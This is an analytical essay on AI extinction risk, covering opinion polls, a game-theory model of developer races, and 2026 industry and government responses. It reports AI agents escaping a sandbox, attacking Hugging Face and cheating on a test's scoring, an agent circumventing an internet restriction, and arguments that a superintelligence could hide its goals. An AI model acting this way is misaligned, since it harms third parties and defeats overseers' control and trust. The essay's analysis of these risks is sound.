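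But a model's answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how it will act, just as the ethicists who condemned eating meat often ate it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when they escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. This is the same kind of cheating as the bucket over the head, but on a larger scale and in systems far more advanced than the one Thorstad questioned. He could fairly answer that cheating on a test is far from seeking power over humanity.

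His argument also doesn't rule out other routes to disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* distinguishes AI with bad goals of its own from AI used by people with bad goals. Its example of the second danger is a drug-design system that researchers easily turned to generating thousands of possible chemical weapons. Such misuse doesn't require an AI that seeks power, though a weapon that kills many people is more likely than one that kills everybody.

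The most important reply is that a danger can deserve attention before anyone has proved it. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent by 2100, or about 0.016 per cent per decade, justifies some spending. On Shulman and Thornley's main assumptions, cutting the risk per decade by a tenth would be worth about 10 billion dollars to Americans over ten years. They proposed spending that amount on AI safety and governance, more than ten times what they reported the country was spending. The calculation assumes that the spending would achieve this reduction, and a sceptic can ask why the risk should be 0.12 per cent rather than one in a million.

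The same estimate does little to justify a pause. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, removing the whole 0.12 per cent risk would justify a delay of less than three weeks for people who care only about how long they live. A convinced sceptic can therefore defend going ahead with AI much more easily than spending almost nothing on making it safe.

### What the public believes and wants

Most of the public doesn't share this scepticism. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A September 2026 poll for Politico covered the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*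 reports.

The public therefore seems at least as alarmed as AI researchers, half of whom put the chance at 10 per cent or less. It is also more pessimistic about AI in general. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But in another study, the public predicted less AI progress than experts did in 71 per cent of the forecasts. Any gap in voters' knowledge is more likely to be about how soon powerful AI could arrive than about whether it could be dangerous.

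Majorities or near-majorities also favour caution in polls about policy. A 2025 Gallup survey asked Americans to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI as fast as possible. The table's other results date from September 2026 and come from Irtafax, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

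| Poll | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States | 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 9% |
| Data for Progress, likely US voters | 68% support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 25% |
| AP-NORC, United States | 64% think AI is developing too fast | 8% would like it faster |
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States | 55% think slowing AI would be good | 13% |
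| Politico, six countries | 45 to 51% want a pause | 31 to 40% |

Three of these polls followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned on 8 September that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The publicity may have raised support for caution, but it is very unlikely to explain the 68 per cent in the Data for Progress poll, which was published the day after he resigned. That poll's question described a bill whose purpose was safety. Support was lower in the Politico poll, which presented the alternative to a pause as continuing for the sake of significant benefits. Climate surveys had also found less support for action when the question mentioned a sacrifice.

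These polls also don't show how much the issue matters to people. Coleman's respondents ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight goals, and a voter can sincerely favour a pause but choose a candidate because of hospitals or taxes. SmarterArticles points out that people can read a warning about extinction and, within the hour, ask a chatbot to draft an email. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since one person's email barely affects the risk.

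There is less systematic evidence about what officials understand, but many have heard the warnings. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that if the people developing AI were clear about it, politicians should be too, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. An official can repeat a warning without knowing why AI is hard to control or which safeguards would work.

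Competition between countries divides people who may agree about the danger. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. Yet in the Politico poll, almost half of those who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A voter who holds this view may understand the danger and want to avoid it, but expect a rival country to build the same systems anyway.

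## 2023 to 2026: AI developers and governments that acknowledge the risk and continue

In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three were among more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. All three companies have since built much more powerful systems.

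The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion that the warning was marketing, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But Hinton had just left Google and had no product to promote, and Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. The executives who signed had heard of the danger, so factual ignorance is a poor explanation of what they did next. Their signatures don't show, however, whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 30.

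### Reasons to continue

Developers may think that the benefits outweigh the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful developers can make the risks very small. Building AI carefully is no moral failing if he is right, and even if he is wrong, he may only have overestimated what careful engineering can do. Experts who know the same facts disagree about this.

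They may also give most weight to themselves and to other people now alive. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. To someone with that experience, delay also means that people die. Bostrom's person-affecting calculation shows how far this reasoning can go. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research organisation Epoch AI, has said that he supports faster development partly so that he, his parents and his friends can benefit, and that he accepts some extra risk for this. He also doubts that AI will violently take over, so his position depends on both how dangerous he thinks AI is and whose interests he puts first.

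Companies also have a financial reason to continue. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion, while their leaders were calling for a slower pace.

Scientists may simply want to know whether something can be done. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about its uses afterwards. Hinton told the New Yorker in 2015 that he continued his research, despite expecting governments to misuse it, because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than profit does, but his evidence, mainly the heroic tone in which Amodei ended an essay, is weak.

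Finally, developers may fear that if they stop, somebody less careful will continue. A person can have all these reasons at once and may not know which matters most, so their conduct is better evidence than their explanations. Someone who continues because they think the risk is small should slow down when they learn that it is larger, and someone who continues out of fear of rivals should slow down if those rivals do. A person who wants money, glory or a discovery has a reason to continue in both cases.

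### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between AI developers. The model includes both values and knowledge, and either can change while the other stays the same.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

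A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds another winning. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. People who care about humanity as a whole should usually have low enmity, because a cure for cancer is just as useful if a competitor finds it. But they may have high enmity towards a dictatorship if they expect it to use AI to oppress millions.

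Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader took complete precautions, the follower could win by cutting its safety to just below 0.7. It would then have a nearly 70 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. The leader prevents this by cutting its safety to 0.3, so that the follower could win only by giving up every precaution. The leader therefore wins with a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

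If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can stop cutting its safety level at 0.6. The follower could still win with a safety level of 0.3, but that would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so this leader would take complete precautions if enmity were 0.3 or less.

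The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all their possible capabilities. A higher µ means that capability matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
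| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk in every case where the risk is above zero. Knowledge usually increases the risk. In the first row, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But the cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

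Knowing a rival's capability can also lower the risk. In the last row, the risk is lower when both teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. Good values don't always eliminate the risk. When µ is 2 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls only to about 8 per cent as enmity approaches zero, because a weak team that took full precautions would lose to a rival that hadn't. Adding competitors can raise the risk more than knowledge or enmity does. With five teams instead of two, the first risk in the table rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

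Knowledge in this model means knowing who is ahead. Every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to skip precautions, so the model shows how people who fully understand the danger could still run an enormous risk. It leaves out courts, customers and treaties, and assumes that only the first AI matters. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race allows. Several AI developers said in 2026 that they wanted such an agreement.

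### From a promise to pause to a request for help

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

The next month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leaders in the racing model behave the same way, because a larger lead lets them take more precautions without being overtaken. The change is good evidence that competition affects how companies behave,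 but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's main fear was a reckless rival, since a company that only wanted to protect its income would have made the same change.

By June, Anthropic was saying that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced work. Within four months of weakening its promise to stop alone, the company had spoken in favour of everyone slowing down together. This resembles Hardin's commons, in which herdsmen benefit from restraint only if they all hold back.

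On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its central complaint, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

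The letter may have corrected some pluralistic ignorance, because an engineer who privately wanted a slower pace could now see how many colleagues agreed. But signers risked little when so many others had signed, and signing didn't commit them to stop work. Jacob Coxon gave up considerably more when he resigned from Anthropic in September.

### What changed after the July incident

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. It paused training again in September after an agent got around a restriction on internet access,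 and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

Amodei also changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the July incident had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

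Bostrom still thought that the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling systems that can. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could study the dangerous behaviour directly, and he thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. In his simplest timing model, people who cared only about how long they lived would wait two years if waiting halved a 10 per cent risk.

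These events come fairly close to the counterfactual test, in which beliefs are corrected and values stay the same. Nothing suggests that Altman or Amodei came to care more about humanity in the summer of 2026, yet both became more cautious after seeing what their systems could do. This supports the ignorance explanation, even for people who had publicly acknowledged the danger three years earlier. They knew that AI might be dangerous but not how it would misbehave or how soon.

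However, more than knowledge had changed. A second attack on another company could have brought lawsuits and new laws, so a purely selfish executive would have paused too. Altman's word "viscerally" suggests that he was reacting to a feeling as well as to new facts, which recalls Anders's gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. The first pause was also short, since OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run before the end of August.

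### Would they stop if everybody did?

Amodei proposed to slow down in three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need help from governments because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

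Altman said that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, and Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse but not from an accident inside a company, where the July incident began.

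In November Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. A pause that included China would remove the first reason but leave the other two. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's reasons suggest he would not. If so, fear of rivals explains why Anthropic doesn't slow down more by itself, but it doesn't explain why its chief executive wants to build the technology at all.

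Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out, or why it would then keep its word. The second worry is reasonable because the policy Anthropic changed in February had also included a promise to stop under certain conditions.

Amodei defends taking part in the race by arguing that a leading company can draw others towards better behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition could plausibly improve safety this way, even if rivals care only about hiring. But as Mowshowitz points out, a company at the front also encourages the others to go faster. Whether Anthropic has made the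 race safer depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

Mowshowitz wrote in December that the companies had let the evaluators in but had not given them everything an employee would see, to protect their intellectual property. Each company may sincerely want an outsider to verify its precautions and still not want a rival to learn how its models work. The racing model partly supports that distinction. Proof that everyone is taking precautions could make an agreement possible, while information about who is ahead can make the race more dangerous.

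Amodei's policy towards China has a similar tension. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that democracies can slow down without losing their lead. In the racing model, a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.4. Doubling the lead would double the safety, but if the restrictions also doubled the enmity, safety would stay at 0.4. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China responded with hostility, dismissing Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

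### Governments in 2026

The US government began 2026 in favour of fast AI development with few rules. In May it signed agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws said that the summer's incidents should be a "warning shot".

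President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto reports. On 29 September, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

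The accord might prevent some careless accidents, but a company could obey all of it without slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord does little to reassure a company that fears less careful competitors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests.

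Trump's reasons seem to differ from those of the executives. In November he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and opposed any international regulation that would stifle it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he believes this, he is not knowingly accepting a large chance of extinction in order to win. He probably refuses to slow down partly because he thinks the risk is low and partly because of rivalry with China, but his remarks don't show which matters more to him.

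In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and it would not limit how powerful either country's systems become. But it suggests that both leaders recognise the danger of losing control of AI, at least in war.

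Three days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly superior intelligence. He called on researchers to leave the "default path", but he continued to lead AI work at Meta, one of the largest companies developing AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and asked how many more such warnings lawmakers needed before acting.

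### Will visible danger lead to an agreement?

Toby Ord expects warnings to become more persuasive as the danger becomes easier to see. In July 2026 he argued that people who think the United States and China will never agree to forgo superintelligence wrongly assume its dangers will remain abstract. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but if progress is gradual, they will later be able to observe the danger in what existing systems do. Leaders who believe their own families and countries are in danger may then act from self-preservation, without needing to accept a philosophical argument about future generations.

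Ord also thinks that neither country could safely try to win the race. If the United States were about to build a system that could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack first. He is more hopeful than most people about checking compliance, because the Cold War rivals found ways that nobody had thought of at first. The United States cut bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side could see them from above. Ord suggests that countries could destroy equal amounts of computing power in a similar way.

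Events after July 2026 partly support him. One incident that hurt nobody led to pauses and outside evaluators, and probably helped bring about the accord. But none of these measures prevents anyone from building superintelligence. The events that show most clearly how dangerous a technology is also tend to show how powerful it is. The Soviet bomb of 1949, for example, led the United States to build more weapons. A leader who sees AI agents break into well-defended computers may want either an agreement or better agents.

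Some dangers only become visible when it is too late. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The bomb's designers expected 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused an international scandal. Yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not ban tests in the atmosphere until 1963, and then went on testing underground.

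Nielsen argues more generally that technology can create new dangers faster than institutions usually respond to them. The world survived the long, nine-year wait after Castle Bravo, but if AI systems begin to improve one another quickly, the same delay could cover many generations of them. Ord himself warns that compressing five years of progress into one could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise have prompted people to act.

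An advanced system might also hide the danger. Haggstrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, could understand its situation well enough to conceal its goals and abilities. The agents in the July incident were caught, but that is weak evidence that a more capable system would be. Ord's argument therefore works best for AI that improves gradually and misbehaves openly.

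Ord also hopes that AI researchers will come to see some kinds of work as shameful, even without a visible disaster. Scientists could probably clone a human being, and many intellectuals a century ago expected governments to breed better people once they knew how, yet almost nobody does either. Ord attributes this mainly to a change in what people consider acceptable, since no inspectors watch every laboratory. But neither cloning nor eugenics promises a country military supremacy or a company hundreds of billions of dollars, so a norm against building superintelligence would have to withstand much stronger incentives.
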